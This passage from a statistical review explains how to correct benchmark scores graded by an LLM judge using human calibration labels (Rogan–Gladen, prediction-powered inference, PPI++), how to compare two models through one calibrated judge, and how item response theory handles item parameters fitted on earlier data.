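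### Spending a fixed number of human labels

The two kinds of calibration answer are not equally useful. In the example, the true-negative rate adds five times as much variance as the true-positive rate, so it deserves more of the labels. Lee and colleagues propose the ratio

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}},$$

with rough values of the rates from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. For 200 labels, the rule gives 119 wrong answers and 81 right ones, which lowers the standard error from 5.6 points to 5.4. The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1. Minimising the variance formula directly would give 139 and 61, and a standard error of 5.3.

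Dropping the judge may help more. If people graded 200 randomly chosen test answers and the evaluators used only their grades, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/200}$, or 3.5 points. That is well below the corrected score's standard error, which is at least 5.0 points even with unlimited test answers.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score has the lower variance, assuming unlimited test answers and many labels. If the judge's two rates are equal, they must be above about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps only if the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. Votes are hard for any judge to predict because people often disagree about which of two answers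 is better. Judges may do better on questions with clear solutions.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate wastes part of what the human labels contain. It uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, but if the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the share that people mark right is itself an estimate of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the raw score and subtract the judge's average error on the labelled answers:

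$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \bar e, \qquad e_j = \hat y_j - y_j.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average of $e_j$ over the $m$ calibration answers. The judge's mark for answer $j$ is $\hat y_j$ and the human mark is $y_j$, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose the 200 calibration answers are a random sample of the model's answers, with 80 right and 120 wrong. The judge passes 72 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones, or 54% of the 200. This is 14 points above the 40% that are actually right, so we subtract 14 points from the raw score of 54% to get a corrected score of 40%.

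The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y - y)}{m}.$$

Calibration error enters through the second term. The nuisance parameter is now the judge's average error, and the derivative of the score with respect to it is −1, so this is again the two-step formula with a zero cross term. Because the formula doesn't divide by $J$, a weak judge widens the error bars much less.

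Plain prediction-powered inference can still be worse than human grading alone. In the example its standard error is 3.54 points, against 3.46 for the human labels by themselves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic dealt with this in *PPI++* (2023) by adding a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

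The first term is the share of calibration answers that people marked right. The bracket is the judge's raw score on the test data minus its raw score on the calibration data. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores, and when $\lambda$ is 1, it is plain prediction-powered inference. PPI++ uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the estimate's variance, which is 0.48 in the example.

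When the calibration answers are a random sample, the bracket is zero on average, so $\lambda$ affects only precision, like the multiplier $b$ in the earlier example of an unusually easy set of questions. Evaluators with large samples can ignore the error in estimating $\lambda$, but those with small samples need to be more careful. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the human labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$. This threshold is about 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.35 with ten.

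Fiedler shows that the same formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate when $\lambda$ is $1/J$. The table applies the four choices to the example, with 200 calibration answers. The standard errors assume that these answers are a random sample and that 40% of them are right. The last column gives the average estimate if half of them are right but the model's true accuracy is still 40%.

| Method | λ | Standard error, 1,000 test answers | Standard error, unlimited test answers | Estimate if half the calibration answers are right |
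|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 50% |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 2.9 points | 2.8 points | 47% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 3.5 points | 3.2 points | 44% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 5.4 points | 4.7 points | 40% |

The case for PPI++ is strong when the calibration sample is random. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples even the plain version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong grades, PPI++ reaches the smallest variance any standard estimator can have. Maximum likelihood does equally well if it fits the accuracy and both error rates to all the data at once. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when both of the judge's rates were 60%.

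Chen and colleagues also tested three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as calibration data. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the plain version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were of little use because they covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

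Beating Rogan–Gladen shows little here, because these judges, whose $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, added no visible precision. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the square-root formula those votes alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. A more accurate predictor can add a lot of precision. With a computer-vision model, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

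### When the mix of right and wrong answers changes

Lee and colleagues knew of these efficiency results but chose Rogan–Gladen for the reason shown in the last column of the table. Evaluators often collect calibration answers in advance and may include similar numbers of right and wrong ones to measure both error rates. The model they test later will usually get a different share of answers right.

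With 100 right and 100 wrong calibration answers, the judge passes 60% and people pass 50%. The judge's average error is then 10 points instead of 14, and plain prediction-powered inference gives 44%. PPI++ does worse, at 47%, because it relies more on the accuracy of the calibration answers, which makes it precise when they are a random sample. Rogan–Gladen uses only the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers separately, so it still gives 40%. More labels with the same mix would not bring the plain prediction-powered or PPI++ estimates closer to 40%.

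Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They held the model's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of right answers in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased, but the estimator used in prediction-powered inference was biased whenever that share differed from 50%. By the formula above, its bias is 10 points when the share is 25% or 75%.

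The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration answers are a random subset, and leave to future work the case where the mix of answers differs from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues already covered that case in their original paper, with a version of their method that inverts the matrix of the classifier's error rates. For right-or-wrong grades, this version gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. They used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images.

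PPI++ is the better method if people can grade a random sample of the model's answers from this evaluation. If the evaluators have only an older labelled set, or one whose mix of correct and incorrect answers was chosen, they need Rogan–Gladen, which gives a wider interval. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels changes that mix on purpose, so it requires Rogan–Gladen.

### What each method assumes

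When the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test data, the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's two rates are the same in both. Fiedler measured how much these rates can vary with the model that wrote the answers. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large passed 99% of the right answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Such variation is a particular danger when several models share one calibration.

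If the rates in the test data differ from those in the calibration data by $\Delta q_0$ and $\Delta q_1$, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}.$$

In the example, if the judge passed 80% of the correct answers on the test instead of 90%, the corrected score would fall from 40% to about 33%. Dividing by $J$ makes this error larger for weaker judges.

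Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample from the same population as the test answers. The judge's error rates can then vary with an answer's length, style or difficulty without biasing the estimate, because the sample reflects that variation. The same sampling would protect Rogan–Gladen too. The usual formulas also assume that evaluators don't choose which items to label based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation make this assumption, and develops a method for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

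Both methods assume that the human labels are correct and that the evaluators fixed the judge before they looked at the calibration data. If they rewrite the judge's instructions until its marks agree with the labels, its measured error will be too small. Song and colleagues showed this effect when predicting house prices from satellite images. When they trained the prediction model on the same houses they used for the correction, the intervals were too narrow and their coverage fell below the nominal level.

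## Two models compared through one calibrated judge

Evaluators often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact accuracy. If they correct both raw scores with the same estimated judge rates, most of the calibration error cancels in the difference.

Take the judge from the last section, with a true-negative rate $q_0$ of 0.7 and a true-positive rate $q_1$ of 0.9, each estimated from 100 calibration answers. Model A's true accuracy is 40% and model B's is 45%. Each model answers its own 1,000 questions, and the expected raw scores are 54% and 57%. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, where $J$ is again the sum of the two rates minus one, the difference between the corrected scores is

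$$\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_A=\frac{\hat p_B-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}-\frac{\hat p_A-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}=\frac{\hat p_B-\hat p_A}{\hat J}.$$

The offset $1-\hat q_0$ is the same for both models, so it cancels in the difference between their scores, and an error in $\hat J$ only rescales that difference. Suppose the calibration data happen to give a true-negative rate of 0.75 instead of 0.70. Model A's corrected score rises from 40% to 44.6% and model B's from 45% to 49.2%, but the gap between them shrinks only from 5 percentage points to 4.6.

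### The variance of the difference

The two-step formula for independent data again has one part for the test answers and one for the calibration. The derivative of the difference with respect to $q_0$ is $-(\theta_B-\theta_A)/J$, and the derivative with respect to $q_1$ is the same. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_A)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}\right]+\frac{(\theta_B-\theta_A)^2}{J^2}\left[\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

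The derivatives for a single model contain $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which can't both be small, while those for a difference contain only the gap between the models, here 0.05. The table gives the resulting standard errors.

| Quantity | Test answers | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's accuracy | 2.6 points | 5.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Model B's accuracy | 2.6 points | 4.8 points | 5.4 points |
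| B minus A | 3.7 points | 0.5 points | 3.7 points |

Calibration contributes more than three quarters of the variance of model A's score but only about 1.5% of the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. The 200 labels are therefore ample for ranking the models, but far too few to estimate either model's score precisely.

An evaluator who had only the two total standard errors might combine them as if they were independent, which gives $\sqrt{5.6^2+5.4^2}$, or about 7.8 points. That is more than twice the correct value, because the calibration errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.997 and nearly cancel in the difference. The mistake matters more as the benchmark grows. With 4,000 answers per model, the correct standard error is 1.9 points, and a 5-point gap is clearly significant. Assuming independence still gives 7.2 points, and would give at least 6.9 however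 many test answers were added. A leaderboard that prints only a corrected interval for each model doesn't give readers enough information to compare two of them, so it should also report the differences with their own standard errors.

The calibration part grows in proportion to the gap. In this example it is about 9% of the gap, so it matches the contribution of the test answers only when the models are about 40 points apart. It is zero if the two models are equally accurate, so an evaluator who only wants to test whether the models differ can compare the raw scores and ignore the calibration, much as a researcher can use the naive standard error to test whether a predicted regressor has a nonzero coefficient.

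Fiedler also derives the variance for the more common design, in which both models answer the same questions. Its test part uses the variance of the difference between the judge's two marks on each question. If those marks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error with 1,000 questions falls from 3.7 points to 3.1.

### When the judge's rates differ between the models

The cancellation requires the judge to have the same two rates on both models' answers. Suppose the evaluators measured the rates on model A's answers, and the judge recognises 90% of A's right answers but only 80% of model B's. Model B's expected raw score is then 52.5%, and its corrected score is 37.5%. The evaluators would conclude that B is 2.5 points worse than A, although it is 5 points better.

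Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's bias doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every model, but can reverse the ranking if it varies between models. They also show that a high rate of agreement with the true labels does little to prevent such reversals. If a judge agrees with the true labels on 85% of each model's answers, and nothing else is known about its errors, its raw scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 30 percentage points.

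In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates were equal. The first set of runs kept the difference in $J$ between the models at 0.05 and varied the level of $J$. Intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of $J$, and the problem worsened as $J$ fell. The second set fixed $J$ at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other, whose answers became easier to judge. By the time the two values of $J$ differed by 0.3, the corrected difference had more bias and lower coverage than the raw difference in scores.

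Fiedler also gave each model its own calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen correction then lost most of its bias but was very noisy. PPI++, the form of prediction-powered inference that adjusts how much weight the judge gets, kept its coverage close to 95% throughout the first set of runs and was fairly stable in the second. PPI++ can't do as well with a shared calibration. The judge shrinks every true gap by the factor $J$, so any method that uses only the shared rates has to divide by $J$ to recover the gap, which also magnifies any mismatch.

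These simulations are a mild test. When both rates are higher for one model, the resulting errors in its corrected score partly cancel, but they add up when one rate is higher and the other lower.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler's case study compares two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions served as calibration data and the rest as test data. The shared calibration used only Qwen's labelled answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a challenger whose answers nobody had labelled.

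In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than the other model (76.6% against 71.8%). The table shows each method's estimate of the difference, with a 95% interval. The last column shows how many of the method's eight intervals contained the true difference, with one interval for each combination of subject (biology, mathematics, law or engineering) and judge.

| Method | Label budget | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Intervals containing the truth |
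|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | 2 of 8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | single | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | 2 of 8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | double | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | 8 of 8 |
| PPI++, separate | single | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | 7 of 8 |
| PPI++, separate | double | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) | 6 of 8 |

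With either judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 far behind, and the whole interval for the difference had the wrong sign. This happened because of the gap in true-positive rates mentioned earlier. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The right answers it missed lowered Gemma 3's raw score by about 17 points compared with what Qwen's rates would imply, and the correction counted them as wrong. It then divided by the $J$ for Qwen's answers, which was only 0.38, and this turned the 17 points into about 46. Gemma 3's corrected accuracy was 24%.

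PPI++ estimated the right direction, but three of its four biology intervals lay entirely above the true difference. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor. On Gemma 3's answers, $J$ was 0.09 for Mistral Large as judge and 0.18 for the other judge. The miss may also be partly bad luck in the random split, since PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers when the judge is weak, and both judges' estimates used the same ones. Because of this overlap, the eight comparisons are not independent tests. Still, with the same number of labels, seven PPI++ intervals contained the true difference, while only two shared Rogan–Gladen intervals did.

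### Why a wider interval doesn't help

A mismatch between the models' rates causes bias, which the standard error doesn't measure. In the example above, applying model A's rates to model B makes B's score about 7.5 points too low, whichever samples the evaluators draw. With 100,000 test answers per model and the same calibration data, the 95% interval for B minus A would run from about −3.4 to −1.6 points, far from the true gap of 5.

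In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) removed calibration noise from a partly synthetic benchmark by giving the correction the judge's exact average rates in the calibration population, as if it had unlimited labels. The four agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) differed in the kinds of attempts they produced, and the judge's accuracy depended on the kind of attempt. The intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs ranked the four agents correctly.

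Evaluators could widen the interval by the largest bias they consider possible, but they would need evidence for that limit, and it would have to be very small to be useful. If each of the judge's rates could differ by up to 5 points between the models, the bias could reach 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 points in either direction, which is more than the gap they are trying to measure.

### How often the rates differ

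In the largest study of this kind, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three judges graded the work of 35 coding agents on 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to determine whether a fix works. One judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted between 9.5% and 90% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. On the same issues, judges accepted failed fixes from stronger agents more often than those from weaker ones. Calibrating a judge on an older, weaker version of a model will therefore tend to overstate its successor's score.

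Li measured the effect on 20 pairs of related versions, such as a model and its upgrade. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates raised the average error in the difference between their scores from 3.8 points to 19.5, and was worse than no correction in 59 of 60 comparisons. Some of this increase is ordinary noise divided by a small $J$, but the error rose fivefold in the real data and only about 1.7-fold in simulations of a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent. The increase was smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, from 3.5 points to 5.2, though it graded only part of the sample because of an outage.

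One of Li's cases shows how such a difference can arise. In simulated retail customer service, GPT-4o's task completion rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored it 17.8 points higher. Claude routinely used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn. The service policy forbade this, but the benchmark's reward did not account for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge applied a stricter standard than the benchmark and penalised a habit that only Claude had.

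A judge is most likely to rank two models wrongly when their performance is close. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared raw judge scores with verified task success for 25 customer-service agents. The judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were less than 10 points apart, but in under 1% of pairs that were far apart. *GAUGE* also found that recalibrating the judge did not carry over to data outside the calibration sample.

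Some evidence is more favourable to shared calibration. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's net bias was −4.1 points on items recommended by a model from its own vendor and −3.9 points on the others, though the bias varied between catalogues. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that calibrating an automatic grader on three web agents improved its predictions for a fourth. Better predictions of individual outcomes don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the difference between two agents, because a small bias in the average can still exceed a small gap.

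### What to check first, and what it costs

Fiedler proposes that evaluators estimate $J$ separately for each model, along with the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. If $J$ is low, corrected scores are unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, a shared calibration is hard to defend. Both warning signs were clear in biology, where the difference in $J$ with Mistral Large was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

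Fiedler stresses that passing this check is not enough. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

The difference in $J$ can also hide a mismatch, because a higher true-positive rate can offset a lower true-negative rate. In engineering, Mistral Large's true-negative rate was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero, but its true-positive rate was about 5 points higher, and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore also compare the two rates separately. That would have flagged the mismatch here and for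 Mistral Large in mathematics, though not for Gemma 4 31B in mathematics.

Each of these checks requires labelled answers from both models, and the main reason to share a calibration was to avoid collecting them. Fiedler notes that sharing reduces labelling only in later evaluations, once evaluators have established that a judge treats a particular set of models alike. A small check can easily miss a difference that matters. In the worked example, where a 10-point drop in the true-positive rate reversed the ranking, a check with 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each model would find a significant difference in $J$ only about 23% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,100 labels in total. If people graded that many randomly chosen answers, half from each model, their grades alone would estimate the difference in accuracy with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the evaluators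 wouldn't need the judge.

A better use of a second set of labels is to calibrate each model on its own answers. The table compares the options for the worked example, assuming that the human-graded answers for PPI++ are a random sample of each model's output.

| Method | Human labels | Standard error of B minus A | Valid if the judge's rates differ between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 200 | 3.7 points | No |
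| PPI++, separate | 200 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| PPI++, separate | 400 | 4.1 points | Yes |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 4.9 points | Yes |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 400 | 7.8 points | Yes |

The figure of 7.8 points, which was wrong for a shared calibration, is correct when each model has its own, because the calibration errors are then independent. PPI++ with 400 labels is almost as precise as the shared correction and doesn't depend on the judge treating the two models alike. Ameur and colleagues got a similar result by having people grade a random sample of each agent's attempts, which raised coverage from 1.6% to about 94–95%. They also measured the judge's rates separately for 48 kinds of attempt, but this needed far more data. With 4,800 calibration labels, the average error was still 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people graded a random 12% of the attempts.

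The judge may save few labels in this design. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The saving is usually smaller for a comparison, because two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the judge helps only where they differ. In Li's example, two versions differ by 5 points overall and get different results on a quarter of 300 tasks. To detect the gap with 80% probability, evaluators would have to label both versions' results on about 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one.

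## Ability estimated from questions whose difficulty was fitted earlier

Evaluators also reuse question difficulties estimated from earlier data. If one model answers 60% of an easy set correctly and another answers 50% of a hard set, the raw scores don't show which model is better. Item response theory puts both on one scale by estimating each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from a record of who answered which questions correctly. Psychologists developed the method for exams, and testing organisations commonly estimate the difficulties from a pretest, then reuse them to score everyone who sits the exam later. The pretest is the calibration step, and its test-takers are the calibrators.

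### The two-parameter logistic model

A widely used version gives the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. A test-taker one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance if the discrimination is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so calibration software usually sets the mean ability of the population the calibrators come from to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

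To score a new test-taker, evaluators insert the estimated difficulties and discriminations and find the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. With $u_j$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate solves

$$\sum_j a_j\,[u_j-P_j(\hat\theta)]=0.$$

The naive standard error is $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)=\sum_j a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$ is the test's Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine the ability. A question contributes most when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, and almost nothing when a right or wrong answer is nearly certain.

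Suppose a test has 40 questions, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A test-taker who gets 32 right has an estimated ability of ln(32/8), or 1.39, with a naive standard error of 0.40. If the calibration had put every difficulty 0.1 too low, the ability estimate would also be 0.1 too low. The effect of an error in discrimination depends on how far the test-taker's ability is from the questions' difficulty. If the calibration had put every discrimination at 1.1 instead of 1, the estimate would fall from 1.39 to 1.26. For someone with 39 right answers it would fall from 3.66 to 3.33, and for someone with 20 it wouldn't change.

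### The correction for a separate calibration sample

Cheng and Yuan (2010), in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, derived a corrected standard error for this design. In the notation used for the general formula, their result is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{I(\theta)}+d'V_1d.$$

The nuisance parameters are the difficulty and discrimination of each question, and $V_1$ is their variance matrix. The term $1/I(\theta)$ is the naive variance $V_2$. The vector $d$ holds the derivatives of the estimated ability with respect to each nuisance parameter, so $d'V_1d$ corresponds to $V_2CV_1C'V_2$. The cross term is zero because the calibrators and the later test-takers are different people.

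If $w_j$ is question $j$'s share of the test's information, the derivative of the ability estimate is $w_j$ with respect to the question's difficulty and, on average, $-w_j(\theta-b_j)/a_j$ with respect to its discrimination. Independent errors in the difficulties therefore largely average out over a long test, but errors shared by all the questions do not. If the calibrators happen to be 0.1 stronger than the assumed population, every question looks 0.1 easier than it is, and every later ability estimate is about 0.1 too low. For $N$ calibrators with normally distributed abilities, errors in the sample's mean and standard deviation together add about $(1+\theta^2/2)/N$ to the variance of the ability estimate, however many questions the test has.

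Cheng and Yuan therefore ask test developers to publish covariances as well as standard errors. The calibration program they used reported only the covariance between each question's two parameters.

### A simulated mathematics test

Cheng and Yuan tested the correction with 40 retired questions from a national mathematics exam, treating the published difficulties and discriminations as the true values. They simulated calibration samples of 2,000 and 200 people and estimated the question parameters from each. They then simulated 200 test-takers at each of nine abilities from −2 to 2 and scored them with the estimated parameters. The empirical standard error is the spread of the 200 ability estimates at one true ability.

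| True ability | 2,000 calibrators: empirical | Naive | Corrected | 200 calibrators: empirical | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

All three figures are close in the middle of the scale. At 2.0, the naive standard error is about a third too small and the corrected one is nearly right. Cheng and Yuan present this as evidence that the correction matters for very strong and very weak test-takers.

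Comparing the two sample sizes tests that reading. The variance of the fitted question parameters is proportional to $1/N$, so calibration error should add ten times as much variance with 200 calibrators as with 2,000. At ability 2.0, the correction added 0.35 to the variance with 2,000 calibrators and 0.33 with 200. If the 0.35 had all been calibration error, the corrected standard error with 200 calibrators would have been about 2.0, not 0.81. Calibration error can account for at most 0.33 with 200 calibrators, so it can account for at most about 0.03 of the 0.35 with 2,000.

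The pattern at 1.5 is similar. When the number of calibrators fell from 2,000 to 200, the added variance rose only from 0.078 to 0.100. This fits a constant of about 0.075 plus a calibration term that rose from 0.0025 to 0.025. Near zero, the correction behaves as expected, adding about 0.005 with 200 calibrators, the same as the $1/N$ from the shared error.

The constant part may come from how Cheng and Yuan estimate the scoring variance. They use the squared residual, $(u_j-P_j)^2$, as a sandwich estimator does, instead of its expected value, $P_j(1-P_j)$. For a question that a strong test-taker has a 98% chance of answering correctly, the expected value is about 0.02, but the squared residual is 0.96 after a wrong answer and 0.0004 after a right one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few surprising mistakes, whatever the size of the calibration sample. Cheng and Yuan attribute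 the jump at 2.0 to this scoring term, not the calibration term. Residuals are at most part of the explanation, though, because a perfect answer sheet has only tiny residuals, which make the estimated variance smaller. The published averages don't separate the scoring term from the calibration term.

The empirical standard error at ability 2.0 has a different problem. It depends on the score assigned to test-takers who got everything right. They have no finite maximum-likelihood ability, so Cheng and Yuan gave them a score of 4.0, and gave −4.0 to those with no right answers. The hardest question had a difficulty of only 0.8, so perfect scores must have been common at ability 2.0. The published averages and spreads of the question parameters suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of those test-takers had one. This estimate assumes the common convention of multiplying discriminations by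 1.7, without which the small standard errors near zero would be impossible. If a tenth of them scored 4.0 and the rest averaged 1.85, the gap between the two groups alone would contribute 0.42 to the variance, more than half of the observed 0.74.

The comparison is also flawed because Cheng and Yuan describe only one calibration sample of each size, so all 200 test-takers at a given ability were scored using the same fitted questions. An error that shifts all their estimates together doesn't appear in the spread between them. The empirical standard error therefore omits most of what the correction is meant to add. A proper test would draw a new calibration sample in every repetition, as Wan did for the waiting-time model.

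The derivation is the ordinary two-step formula and still holds. But the simulation is poor evidence of how large calibration error is, and the figures at 2.0 mostly reflect a test that was too easy for the people taking it.

### Adaptive tests pick the luckiest questions

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, usually by picking the one with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. Information grows with the square of the discrimination, so this rule favours questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only by chance.

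Suppose 300 questions all have a true discrimination of 1, and the calibration estimates each with a standard error of 0.25. The 30 highest estimates will average about 1.44. The errors average zero over all 300 questions, but choosing the highest estimates favors questions with positive errors, which biases the selected estimates upward. A test built from these 30 questions appears to have about twice its true information, so its naive standard error is about 30% too small even before adding the calibration term.

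Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, used simulations with a pool of 300 questions to measure bias in ability estimates. They varied the number of calibrators answering each question (100, 300 or 500) and the length of the test (20, 30 or 40 questions), and simulated 1,000 test-takers at each of 13 abilities from −3 to 3. When they ignored calibration error, the bias reached 40% of the standard deviation of the calibrators' abilities. It was largest with 100 calibrators and at the ends of the ability scale.

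They compared three remedies. Subtracting an estimate of the bias from each ability estimate cut the bias by 33% in the most extreme cases. Doing this and also averaging each question's information over plausible values of its parameters cut it by 69%. A fully Bayesian method cut it by 84%. This method keeps 10,000 plausible sets of parameters from the calibration and uses them to choose questions and update the ability estimate. With 300 or more calibrators, the Bayesian estimates had almost no bias, while the other two methods did little better than making no correction.

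Part of the Bayesian advantage may come from the calibration step. Fink and colleagues fitted the questions for the Bayesian method with a hierarchical model, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, and used ordinary maximum likelihood for the other methods. They judged the methods by bias and mean squared error rather than coverage, so the study shows which method gives better ability estimates but doesn't directly test the error bars.

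The same selection effect appears when questions are calibrated on language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated question parameters for eight safety benchmarks from the answers of up to 192 models. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and refitted them in the other. The questions kept 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar benchmark. A question's peak information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so a question that keeps 28% has about a thirteenth of the peak information first estimated. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%, but the questions still lost roughly half their information.

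### Language models scored with fixed questions

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced Fluid Benchmarking, a method that applies adaptive testing to language models. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then held the difficulties and discriminations fixed when scoring other models. They mainly used the method to follow six models through training, testing 61 to 94 saved versions of each.

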